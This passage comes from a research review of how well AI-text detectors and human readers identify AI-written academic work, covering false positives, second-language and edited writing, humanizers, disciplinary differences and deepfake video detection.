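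Real abstracts from 2023 to 2025 are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero 8.9%. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts but 26.6% of the theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines, but much of the gap more likely reflects theologians' use of AI or a change in how they write. Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, and it would have flagged about 20 if it mistook theological prose for AI output at anything like 26%.

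### What happens when a new model appears

AI companies release new models every few months, and students can switch to them the same day. A detector then faces an unseen generator, a model whose output was not in the detector's training data. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) studied this by having 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite the same 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal. The versions were released between June 2023 and August 2026.

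They first trained their own classifiers and set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers trained on output from the version they had to judge had a median detection rate of 99.9%. They then imitated the more usual situation, in which a detector's developer has examples only from a company's earlier models. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, the classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites. The other two were GPT-5, for which they caught 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model, for which they caught 3.8%.

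So detectors did not decay gradually as their training data aged. They mostly kept working and then failed abruptly at a particular release. The two failures came at the releases whose vocabulary differed most from that of the company's earlier models. Across all pairs of versions, classifiers transferred less well the more the vocabularies differed, with a rank correlation of −0.85. (A value of −1 would mean that the order of the pairs by vocabulary difference exactly reverses their order by detection rate.)

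Retraining only on new models doesn't solve the problem, because people still use the old ones. Classifiers trained on any of the three newest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. First, they ran all 23 specialised classifiers and counted a flag from any of them. This caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the classifiers' errors had been independent, they would have wrongly flagged about 21%, so they shared some of their mistakes. Second, a single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites even though its training data included examples of them.

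Universities buy finished detectors and cannot control how vendors train them, so the result for Pangram is more relevant to them. Nakajima and Mizuno ran version 3.3.2 on 5,000 human-written abstracts and on 400 rewrites by each AI model version. Pangram wrongly flagged one human-written abstract, or 0.02%. It missed between 6.5% of rewrites, for GPT-5, and 79.8%, for Muse-Glimmer.

GPT-5 was the easiest model for Pangram to detect and the second hardest for classifiers that had not been trained on its output. Pangram's developers had presumably added GPT-5 to their training data by then. Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant relation between a model's release date and the share of its rewrites that Pangram missed. Which model a student uses seems to matter more than how new it is.

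### Why the results disagree

Several of these tests included Pangram, so its results can be set side by side:

| Test | Pangram version | Human texts wrongly flagged | Type of AI text | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | May 2025 | 0 of 1,992 | New passages on a given topic | 1.3–2.7% |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | 0 of 306 | New abstracts based on an article | 2.6–2.7% |
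| Epoch AI, plain request | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | New passages on a given topic | 0% |
| Epoch AI, imitation | 3.3.2 | (same 495) | New passages in an author's style | 10% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | Rewritten human abstracts | 6.5–79.8% |

The false positive rates agree closely, but the rates of missed AI text differ. The last three rows concern the same version of Pangram, so product updates can't explain the difference between them. Differences in the AI texts can. The models in Epoch AI's test wrote 500 words from scratch. Those in Nakajima and Mizuno's test wrote at most about 250 words, took their content from a human abstract, and included versions that Epoch AI did not try. For a university, a clean result from Pangram is therefore much harder to interpret than a flag.

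False positive rates differ greatly between products, as the Florida ranges show, and free detectors usually do worse than the leading commercial ones. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four free detectors, including Binoculars, and each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from each model version. Tufts, Zhao and Li, in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, likewise found that seven free detectors performed poorly on subjects and models new to them. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, found that the ranking of detectors changed considerably with the test collection and the measure of performance.

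Published figures also go out of date quickly. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, weeks after Nakajima and Mizuno tested it. A university that quotes the 0.02% false positive rate in a misconduct case this term is probably quoting a figure for a version it no longer runs.

#### Length

Short texts give detectors less evidence. In Jabarian and Imas's collection, the Amazon reviews averaged 80 words and the novel excerpts 967. With the best threshold for each genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of the reviews and 0.45% of the excerpts. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews and none of the excerpts. The texts differ in genre as well as length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but results on passages under 50 words also suggest that short texts are harder to classify. GPTZero missed between 6% and 13% of the very short Amazon reviews written by the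 two Claude models and Gemini, and Originality.ai returned no score for some short passages. A university should expect more errors on a discussion post or a short exam answer than on an essay.

#### Thresholds

A detector's score has no fixed meaning, so a threshold of 0.5 is not a neutral choice. *Who Writes What* (2025) shows how much the threshold changes the false positive rate on the human texts in RAID. Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, wrongly flagged 47.3% of them at a threshold of 0.25, 23.2% at 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95. GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% at 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95.

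The threshold matters far less for detectors whose scores cluster near 0 and 1. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent abstracts it flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%. Such a detector's verdicts are more stable, but a cautious university gains less by raising the threshold. GPTZero, for example, failed to meet the 0.5% cap.

#### "Mixed" verdicts

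Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text as partly human and partly AI, and testers count this label differently. Epoch AI counted it as a miss, because AI had written the whole passage. Counting it as a detection would have lowered Pangram's share of missed imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a miss only if Pangram called a rewrite fully human. Under Epoch AI's rule, their miss rates would have been at least as high and probably higher.

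Whether a university counts "mixed" labels as AI matters more for honest writers. Isley and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on the admissions essays from the three years before ChatGPT. Pangram labeled no more than 0.1% of essays "AI" in any of those years, but between 1.4% and 2.8% a year were labeled either "AI" or "mixed". GPTZero confidently labeled at most 0.3% "AI" in any year, but between 1.0% and 1.6% were labeled "AI" or "mixed" at any level of confidence. A university that investigates students over "mixed" labels accepts a false positive rate several times higher than the rate for "AI" labels alone.

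Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so the rates per person were higher. In the worst year, Pangram labelled at least one essay "AI" or "mixed" for 11.9% of applicants. If false flags fell at random, a 2.8% rate per essay would affect about 13% of applicants who submitted five. The two figures are close in all three years. So the flags were spread across applicants, with little sign that a few people's writing style drew most of them. This makes a student with 40 false flags less likely, but it means more students would receive at least one.

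#### Genre and the human sample

The error rate measured for a detector can depend heavily on whose writing is tested. Jabarian and Imas found that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.25% of excerpts from old novels. In Epoch AI's test, it wrongly flagged 16 of 165 passages of fiction by modern short-story writers, or about 10%. The detector versions and thresholds also differed, so the choice of writing may not be the whole explanation. Still, the earlier figure would have been a very poor guide to the detector's accuracy on contemporary creative writing.

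The proportion of AI text that a detector misses can also vary by subject. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed 45.2% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5% of those in the social sciences, averaged over all the models. If the pattern holds for coursework, the same software would miss more AI text in a nursing school than in a sociology department. Topic may also affect false positives. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) found considerable numbers of false positives on text from social media, and found that detectors flagged liberal political writing more than conservative writing.

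### How little of the evidence comes from coursework

Professional authors, scientists and reviewers wrote most of the human texts in these tests, and editors had often improved the texts before publication. Students write lab reports, reflective journals, summaries of a set article and answers to a question that 200 classmates are also answering, and none of the large tests covers these. If students write more like a model on such constrained tasks, as Garland expects, a false positive rate measured on published prose will underestimate the rate for their work.

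Of the large samples, the admissions essays are the most similar to student writing. Individual applicants wrote them in response to set questions, in 250 to 500 words. This similarity makes the low rates of confident "AI" labels encouraging. But these applicants have already finished a degree, so the rates may not apply to first-year students.

The admissions data also show that the text around an essay can change a detector's result, which tests on clean text cannot show. The essays came as document files containing headers, applicants' details and the wording of the question. Isley and colleagues removed this extra text before their main analysis and compared the results with and without it. Removing it changed the label for 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. Nobody knows how many of these 865 essays AI had written, but the essays themselves had not changed. A lecturer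 who uploads a whole file, with its cover sheet and assignment question, may get a different result from one who pastes in only the essay.

Even detectors with perfect scores in these tests could produce many false accusations. By the 3/n rule, a detector that made no errors on Epoch AI's 495 human passages could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, and the real limit is higher because each author supplied five passages. The 5,000 abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test lower the limit to about 0.1%, but only for scientific abstracts. For a university that checks 50,000 human-written essays a year, a rate of 0.02% means 10 false flags, 0.1% means 50, and 0.6% means 300.

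A university could get a more relevant false positive rate by running a detector on its own students' work from before November 2022, if privacy law allows it to share the files with the vendor. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to test about 3,000 old essays and find none flagged, then repeat the test whenever the vendor released a new version.

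## Edited, assisted and second-language writing

Tests that compare purely human text with AI text leave out much of what students submit. Many students write a draft and then use software to correct or polish it. Some write in a second language, in a plain style that a detector may mistake for AI output. To study these cases, researchers vary how a text is written and check whether the detector's score changes.

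### Second-language essays in 2023

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study ran seven detectors on 91 second-language essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays, and only two passed all seven. The same detectors wrongly flagged about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

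The two groups also differed in age and in the questions they answered, so this comparison alone can't show that second-language style caused the flags. Liang and colleagues got more convincing evidence by altering the same essays. They asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate fell from 61% to about 12%. They then had ChatGPT simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5% to 57%. Perplexity rose in the enriched essays and fell in the simplified ones, as one would expect if the detectors relied on predictable wording.

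The detectors rated the TOEFL essays as more likely to be human-written after an AI model had edited them. Rewriting also made essays that ChatGPT had written from scratch harder to detect. After ChatGPT rewrote 31 invented admissions essays in literary language, the highest detection rate among the seven tools fell from 100% to 13%.

Pangram, which was not among the products tested, objects that the sample was small and that the researchers labelled AI-modified essays as human. The objection about labels affects only the 12% and 57% figures, because the 61% figure comes from essays written without any AI help.

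But that figure is a poor guide to the detectors universities buy today. Most of the seven tools used GPT-2 to judge the text, and Schnell warns that the results do not necessarily hold for current systems. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* still uses those results to argue that detectors are most likely to accuse the students least able to cope with an accusation.

Newer evidence on second-language writing is thin, and much of it comes from vendors. Pangram reports that version 3.3 produced fewer false positives than version 3.2 on non-native English, but slightly more on human writing that had been put through Google Translate. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a test of the related claim that detectors penalise African writers for careful, formal English. The blogger Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published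 before 2024, and it flagged none. By the 3/n rule, the false positive rate for such articles could still be as high as 2%. A first-year student writing in a third language may also write quite differently from published writers.

### The same documents before and after human editing

When a study compares groups of writers, something other than language may explain the difference between them. *Style as a Confound*, by Park, Jeong and Kim, avoids this problem by comparing each document with an edited version of itself. Its 135,389 pairs come from Wordvice, an editing company, and each contains a text by a non-native speaker and the version a native-speaking editor returned. About half of the documents were academic, and more than a third were for admissions applications. Editors typically added or deleted characters equal to about 17.5% of the original. Wordvice let them use AI tools to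 catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite anything. Jeong works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited prose.

The researchers ran 13 free detectors and no commercial ones. For the 104,752 pairs from before ChatGPT, every flag is a false positive:

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GLTR | 99.8% | 99.9% |
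| Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Log-likelihood | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| DiVeye | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

(Another table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for the same period, such as 88.3% for RADAR and 16.7% for MAGE on the originals.)

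The rates near 100% reflect the thresholds more than the writing. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything at 0.5 or above as AI. For the log-likelihood method, their conversion puts 0.5 at a perplexity of about 148, but the average document's score corresponds to a perplexity of only about 20, so almost any competent English prose would be flagged. The near-zero rate for Binoculars is also doubtful, because the conversion as printed gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, whereas Hans and colleagues designed Binoculars to treat low ratios as a sign of AI.

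MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged fewer than half as many documents after an editor had worked on them. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which rely on a language model's probabilities, flagged more after editing than before. Heavier editing generally changed scores more. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. However, the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes. The overall shift was large enough to count as practically significant by the usual conventions in only 7 of the 13 detectors.

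These results complicate Liang and colleagues' explanation. A native speaker's corrections mostly raised the scores from methods based on predictability, but they should have lowered them if second-language style always looked machine-made. One plausible reason is that language models assign low probability to grammatical mistakes, so correcting them makes a text more predictable. ChatGPT's richer vocabulary had the opposite effect on the TOEFL essays. Language help can therefore make a student's writing look more or less machine-made, depending on the kind of help and the detector.

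*MixDetect* (2026) describes a detector that estimates, word by word, how much an AI model has edited a text. Its overall score reportedly rises after AI editing but hardly changes after ordinary editing by people. This would protect students who pay for a human editor, but not those who get similar help from a chatbot. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* notes that AI models give researchers who are not native English speakers a cheaper alternative to editing services. A university that uses such a detector may therefore investigate only the cheaper kind of help.

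### Human writing that an AI model has polished

Pangram labels AI-assisted text with EditLens, which it trained partly on human texts that a language model had edited. Scores run from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI-generated. In one of Pangram's own examples, the score varied widely with the editing instruction. The company gave ChatGPT a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro with three different prompts. A request to clean it up for a literary journal produced a score of 0.52 and the label "lightly edited". A request for more vibrant language produced 0.79 and "moderately edited". A request to rewrite the paragraph in Ishiguro's style produced 0.89 and "fully AI", although the observations about Ishiguro were still the original writer's.

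Karr and colleagues tested polishing on their 642 published abstracts. Besides having Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts from the articles, they had it rewrite the existing ones, with and without access to the article. The results for the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 are the clearest, because the originals are almost certainly human:

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
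|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| AI rewrite of the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| AI rewrite with the article for reference | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| New abstract written from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

For the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80.1% of the plain rewrites and GPTZero flagged 48.5%. Some of that increase may come from AI use in the originals, since Pangram had already flagged 14.9% of them.

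Whether flagging a rewritten abstract is a mistake depends on whether the rewrite counts as AI text. Nobody observed the actual authors using AI, so Karr and colleagues use what they call proxy labels. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the rewrites. If a rewrite counts as AI text, that is the detection rate, and Pangram missed the other 35.6%. If it counts as a researcher's own work with some language help, 64.4% is an author's risk of being flagged for getting that help. The researchers warn against treating either figure as the false positive rate on unassisted human writing.

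They nevertheless describe the rewrites as "light" edits and a stand-in for permitted assistance, which is generous. They told the model to rewrite the abstract so that it would "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, but did not limit it to correcting grammar or require it to keep the author's sentences. Many universities that allow proofreading would not allow this. The figures therefore apply to students who ask a chatbot to improve a whole passage, and are much less relevant to those who accept a few spelling corrections.

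The threshold also matters. Karr and colleagues counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag, but Pangram labelled its own example "lightly edited" at a score of 0.52. If the scale had not changed between versions, a lecturer would have seen some of the flagged texts labelled as lightly edited. But this can't explain most of the result. At least a quarter of the rewrites of older abstracts scored 1.0 or very close to it, as an entirely AI-generated text would.

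Detectors flag text much less often when the polishing is more restrained. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examined peer reviews written by people and then polished by an AI model. Pangram classified only 3% of them as AI-generated. When the researchers gave the model the reviewed paper, allowed it a generous word limit and left out the instruction to preserve the content, it added new points, and Pangram flagged these reviews more often. Those flags were arguably correct, since the model had contributed to the substance of the review, but a reviewer who had asked only for polishing might not have noticed the additions.

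Pangram's figures for student writing are lower still. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* lists Pangram's results for student texts edited with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini. Pangram 4 labelled 0.01% of them fully AI-generated, compared with 0.18% for the previous generation. These percentages exclude texts that the software labelled AI-assisted. A university that opens cases only over "fully AI" results would therefore investigate very few polished essays. It would investigate many more if it acted on any sign of AI.

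How reliably a flag identifies cheating can depend on the type of polishing. Suppose a course allows students to polish their drafts with AI but not to generate text. Of 100 students, 30 write without AI, 60 polish their own drafts, and 10 have AI write everything. If Pangram flagged their essays at the same rates as the older abstracts in the test by Karr and colleagues, it would flag about 39 of the students who polished and all or nearly all of the 10 who cheated. Only about one in five flagged students would have broken the rule. If it flagged 3% of polished essays, as it did with the peer reviews, about five in six flagged students would have broken the rule.

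AI-polished text probably attracts flags partly because models use certain words more than people do. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. But the paper's 14 general measures of style showed a consistent pattern only for AI generation, not for AI editing. Polished text is therefore harder to recognise from general style than fully generated text, even if a few overused words reveal it.

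### Humanizers

A humanizer is a tool that rewrites AI-generated text so that detectors score it as human. Karr and colleagues ran all their texts through one called Undetectable AI. Pangram had flagged more than 80% of the AI rewrites and new abstracts combined, but after humanizing it flagged 1.5% of those for the older papers and 3.4% of those for the recent ones. GPTZero flagged about 4% of the humanized versions in both periods. In the course with 100 students, the 10 who cheated could therefore use a humanizer and probably all avoid being flagged, while dozens who had followed the rules were flagged.

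The humanized abstracts were also longer, averaging 229 words instead of 180, with fewer long words, fewer academic terms and more repetition. The researchers did not check whether the abstracts still reported the science correctly. A student who submits such a text may avoid being flagged but lose marks for factual errors.

Other tests had different results. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram stood up well to StealthGPT, another humanizer, while the other detectors were less consistent. In the peer-review experiment, Pangram labelled every review in one set of AI-generated reviews as AI before humanization, but afterwards it labelled 44.6% as AI, 48.2% as mixed and only about 7% as fully human. The choice of humanizer seems to matter as much as the choice of detector. Sun, Liao and Ma (2026), in *Trusting AI to detect AI?*, found that a "hybrid editing" strategy, which mixes AI text with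 manual changes, let up to 88% of AI-generated content evade detection.

Detectors have also improved since Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2. Pangram's maker says version 4 catches 98.83% of AI text humanized by 13 commercial tools. But makers of humanizers can test their products against each new detector and adjust the products to evade it, so a high detection rate at launch may not last.

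### Estimating how much of an essay is AI-generated

Some detectors report the percentage of a text that is AI-generated instead of a verdict. If accurate, this percentage should suit rules that permit a limited amount of AI text. Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University tested Turnitin's percentage on 81 essays, some written by people, some by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and some combining the two. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays.

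Turnitin's percentages were less reliable. They were often too high when AI had written between 15% and 40% of an essay, and consistently too low when it had written between 70% and 100%.

Turnitin replied that its scores move in the right direction and that it accepts missing some AI text to avoid false accusations. That policy would explain why its scores were too low for mostly AI-written essays, but not why they were too high for mostly human ones. The company also made the fair point that results might differ between real submissions and a small set of artificially mixed documents. Atamhenwan, who founded an AI company, draws a fairly reassuring conclusion for students who use AI openly and within the rules.

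Overstating the AI share of a text matters most where a university has set a fixed limit. Yicai Global's *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives* reports that many Chinese universities have set warning lines between 20% and 40% for undergraduate theses. Turnitin tended to overstate the share in mostly the same range. If another detector made similar errors, a thesis with 25% AI text could score above a 30% limit.

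Even an accurate percentage can combine very different kinds of editing. *MixDetect* multiplies the scope of AI editing, meaning how much of the text it covers, by its intensity:

overall AI editing = scope × intensity

If an AI model rewrites a quarter of an essay at an intensity of 0.8, the result is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, the same as if it lightly edits the whole essay at an intensity of 0.2. The rewritten quarter might be the student's central argument, while the light editing might only improve the punctuation. *MixDetect* shows which words the AI probably changed, so a lecturer could tell these cases apart. A person would still have to judge whether the changed passages contained what the assignment was meant to assess.

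### Differences between disciplines

Karr and colleagues found more flags outside the sciences, and polishing did not remove the gap. The figures below are for Pangram and the abstracts from 2023 to 2025:

| Field | Originals flagged | AI rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 73.7% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 69.9% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 86.1% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 92.4% |

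The rewrites are more useful than the originals for comparing fields because an AI model had definitely worked on every rewrite. Assuming the abstracts that Pangram originally flagged stayed flagged after rewriting, it also flagged the rewrites of about 90% of the remaining theology abstracts and 73% of the remaining chemistry abstracts. AI rewriting was apparently harder to detect in chemistry.

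Vocabulary may be part of the reason. Abstracts with more long words and more terms from a standard list of academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and those with more numbers and symbols tended to score lower. But this analysis combined originals with rewrites, so the pattern may partly reflect Gemini's tendency to use long academic words.

Sun and colleagues tested 13 free and commercial detectors on more than 280,000 samples of student coursework, theses and engineering code, by far the largest test on the kinds of work that universities mark. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on code and short coursework. The researchers also found significant bias affecting science and engineering subjects, which they attribute to technical writing being formulaic.

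Another 2026 study, by Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah of Sultan Qaboos University, points to lower accuracy in the sciences too. AcademicJobs reports that the study tested Turnitin and Originality.ai on 192 texts, including essays by students learning English. Overall accuracy was 61% for Turnitin and 69% for Originality.ai. Accuracy was 28 to 38 percentage points lower on scientific texts than on humanities texts, according to Arab World Books. These figures don't show whether the detectors missed more AI text or wrongly flagged more human text.

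These findings conflict less than they seem to. If people and models write technical prose in much the same way, a detector can easily miss more AI text in the sciences, as Epoch AI's test suggested, and also wrongly flag more honest work there. Karr and colleagues found higher flag rates in recent theology and political science, perhaps because authors in those fields used AI more. Pangram warns that its detector makes more errors on dense equations and templated writing, which many lab reports contain but few theology essays do. A university would therefore need separate error rates for lab reports and history essays, even if it used the same detector for both.

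### Wording and authorship

A better detector would solve only some of these problems. Schnell distinguishes three tasks: judging whether wording looks human or machine-made, working out how the text was produced, and verifying that a given student wrote it under the required conditions. Detectors assess wording, but misconduct rules usually concern the process or the person, and often also the thinking and effort that the work is supposed to demonstrate.

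Suppose a student researches and writes an essay in Mandarin and has an AI model translate it into English. A detector that flags the essay has classified the wording correctly, because the model chose every English word. The detector's score would be the same in a history course, where the essay may still show exactly the knowledge and reasoning that the lecturer wants to assess, and in an English composition course, where it would not.

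Students can also use AI for most of the thinking behind an essay without it showing in the wording. A student might ask a model for a thesis, a structure, the main objections and suitable sources, and then write every sentence unaided. A text detector would be right to classify that essay as human-written, although the student had skipped most of what the assignment was designed to teach.

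## How well human readers and viewers do

Lecturers might catch AI use that software misses, because they know what the module taught, can check whether a source exists, and may notice an argument that nobody in the class would be likely to make. But human readers' results vary widely, from exam markers who missed nearly every AI-written script to a panel of readers who misjudged one of 300 articles.

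### Exam scripts from invented students

In summer 2023, researchers at the University of Reading submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 to their own university under the names of 33 invented students. They added 63 of these scripts to the 1,134 from real students in five undergraduate psychology modules (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). Students took the exams at home and wrote either four answers of up to 200 words each or a 1,500-word essay, depending on the exam. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a one-sentence instruction, and changed its answers only by deleting any reference lists and doing some minor formatting.

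The markers flagged 4 of the 63 scripts for any kind of poor practice, so 94% went through unnoticed. Only two of the flags mentioned AI. All four were on short-answer scripts, and none of the 17 essays was flagged. With so few scripts, the share such markers would flag in the long run could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

The unflagged AI scripts also scored just over five percentage points higher on average than the students' scripts, which is half the width of a British degree class. Only 16% of the students' scripts scored above the median AI script. The AI scripts did worse than the students' in the one final-year module, but that module had only three AI scripts.

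Nobody had told the markers about the experiment, but they knew that students might use ChatGPT. The university prohibited AI in these exams, and the department had advised markers to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material the module hadn't taught, or cited sources that didn't support their claims. A few markers had put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious scripts. But their main job was to grade, and the researchers counted a script as detected only if a marker formally raised a concern, so unreported suspicions didn't count.

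The experiment can't provide a false positive rate, because nobody knows which of the real students had used AI.

### Readers who use AI for their own writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had much more success with freelancers they hired to look for AI text. The readers judged batches of 60 nonfiction articles. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half from the same headlines. For each article, readers said whether they thought AI had written it, rated their confidence and wrote an explanation.

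In the first batch, four readers who never used AI models, or used them only for things other than writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. At those rates, in a class where 10% of essays were AI-written, only about 11% of their flags would be right, compared with 10% if they picked essays at random. Yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Without any training, five readers who often used AI models for writing or editing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

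These five experienced readers went on to judge four more batches:

| Reader | AI articles caught, first three batches | AI articles caught, o1-pro | AI articles caught, humanized o1-pro | Human articles wrongly flagged, all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| 2 | 88% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
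| Majority of the five | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI articles in the first three batches, and those in one batch were also paraphrased. The AI articles in the final batch came from o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study, so none of the readers had experience with it. Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the signs they looked for, then gave o1-pro the list and told it to avoid those signs. Four of the five readers still identified at least 87% of its articles as AI-generated.

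The majority verdict was wrong about one of the 300 articles, and it never labeled a human-written article as AI-generated. By the 3/n rule, its actual false positive rate on such articles could still be as high as 2%. Of the detectors in the same test, only Pangram did about as well.

However, the five were not a random sample of people who use AI. One had done almost perfectly in a first trial, and the researchers then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. The results show that some untrained people can be very good at this, but not that most frequent users are.

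### Why the markers missed what the readers caught

The lack of a warning can't fully explain the poor result at Reading. The four inexperienced readers knew to look for AI-written text and still did little better than chance. They called more than half of all the articles AI-written. Telling inexperienced markers to watch for AI may therefore lead them to make more accusations without improving their accuracy.

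Practice is the better-supported explanation, because experienced and inexperienced readers judged the same 60 articles under the same instructions. But the comparison involved only nine people, and those who write and edit for a living may also read more attentively.

The kind of text probably mattered too. Magazine articles contain interviews, jokes and vivid descriptions. The experienced readers mentioned originality in 24% of their explanations and the sound of quotations in 22%. A short exam answer has little room for either, and students who attended the same lectures will often give similar answers. Some of the real students at Reading had probably also used ChatGPT, which could have made AI prose seem normal to the markers.

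People can find AI even harder to recognise in conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people chat by text with a human and an AI system and decide which was which. With suitable prompting, three current systems passed as human at least half the time. A university that questions a student by text chat therefore can't be confident that a person is typing the answers.

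Pooling votes explains little of the difference in detection, because even the weakest of the five readers caught 59% of AI articles overall, while markers at Reading caught 6% of AI scripts. Pooling did more to protect human authors. In the final batch, one reader wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 human articles, but none of the 30 received the three votes needed for a majority. The readers paid attention to different things, such as the flow of an article or whether its quotations sounded natural, so they seldom made the same mistakes. At $2 per reader, five opinions on an article cost $10, which a university could afford for a disputed essay but hardly for all its coursework.

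### Viewers and synthetic video

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people correctly judged 57.3% of videos and 52.0% of texts, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval for video ran from 47.8% to 66.6%, so the combined evidence did not clearly show that viewers did better than guessing.

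That average covers very different fakes. *Is this real?* lists earlier video experiments with accuracies from 58% to 89%, and *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment in which viewers recognised 71% of low-quality deepfakes but only 24% of high-quality ones. Diel and colleagues finished their search in October 2024, before the current video generators came out.

Several newer experiments have used those generators. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people film scenes, historical footage and landscapes. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults on everyday scenes made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports three judgments on each of nearly 18,000 videos. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026)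 used clips of one person speaking, made with seven generators.

| Experiment | Synthetic clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 64% |
| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 63% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60% | 72% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 76% |

The clips in *DF26* are the most like a student presentation, as they show someone talking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. About 118 volunteers, mostly from technical universities, watched them without sound for five seconds at a time and called 24% of the real clips fake. If a marker with the same error rates watched 100 student videos, 5 of them generated, the marker would flag about 3 of the generated videos and about 23 of the real ones.

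These viewers could not tell some generated clips from real ones. They labelled as fake only 25% of the clips that the generator LTX 2.3 had made from a still image, and almost the same share of real clips.

Three of the generators could work from either a still image or a written description. Viewers recognised 35% of their clips made from an image and 47% of those made from a description alone. The figure for images matters to universities because a student faking a presentation would probably start with a photograph of themselves. Sarfraz and colleagues found instead that viewers recognised more of the clips made from images (79%) than of those made from text (43%), but they used different software for each method, which may explain their result.

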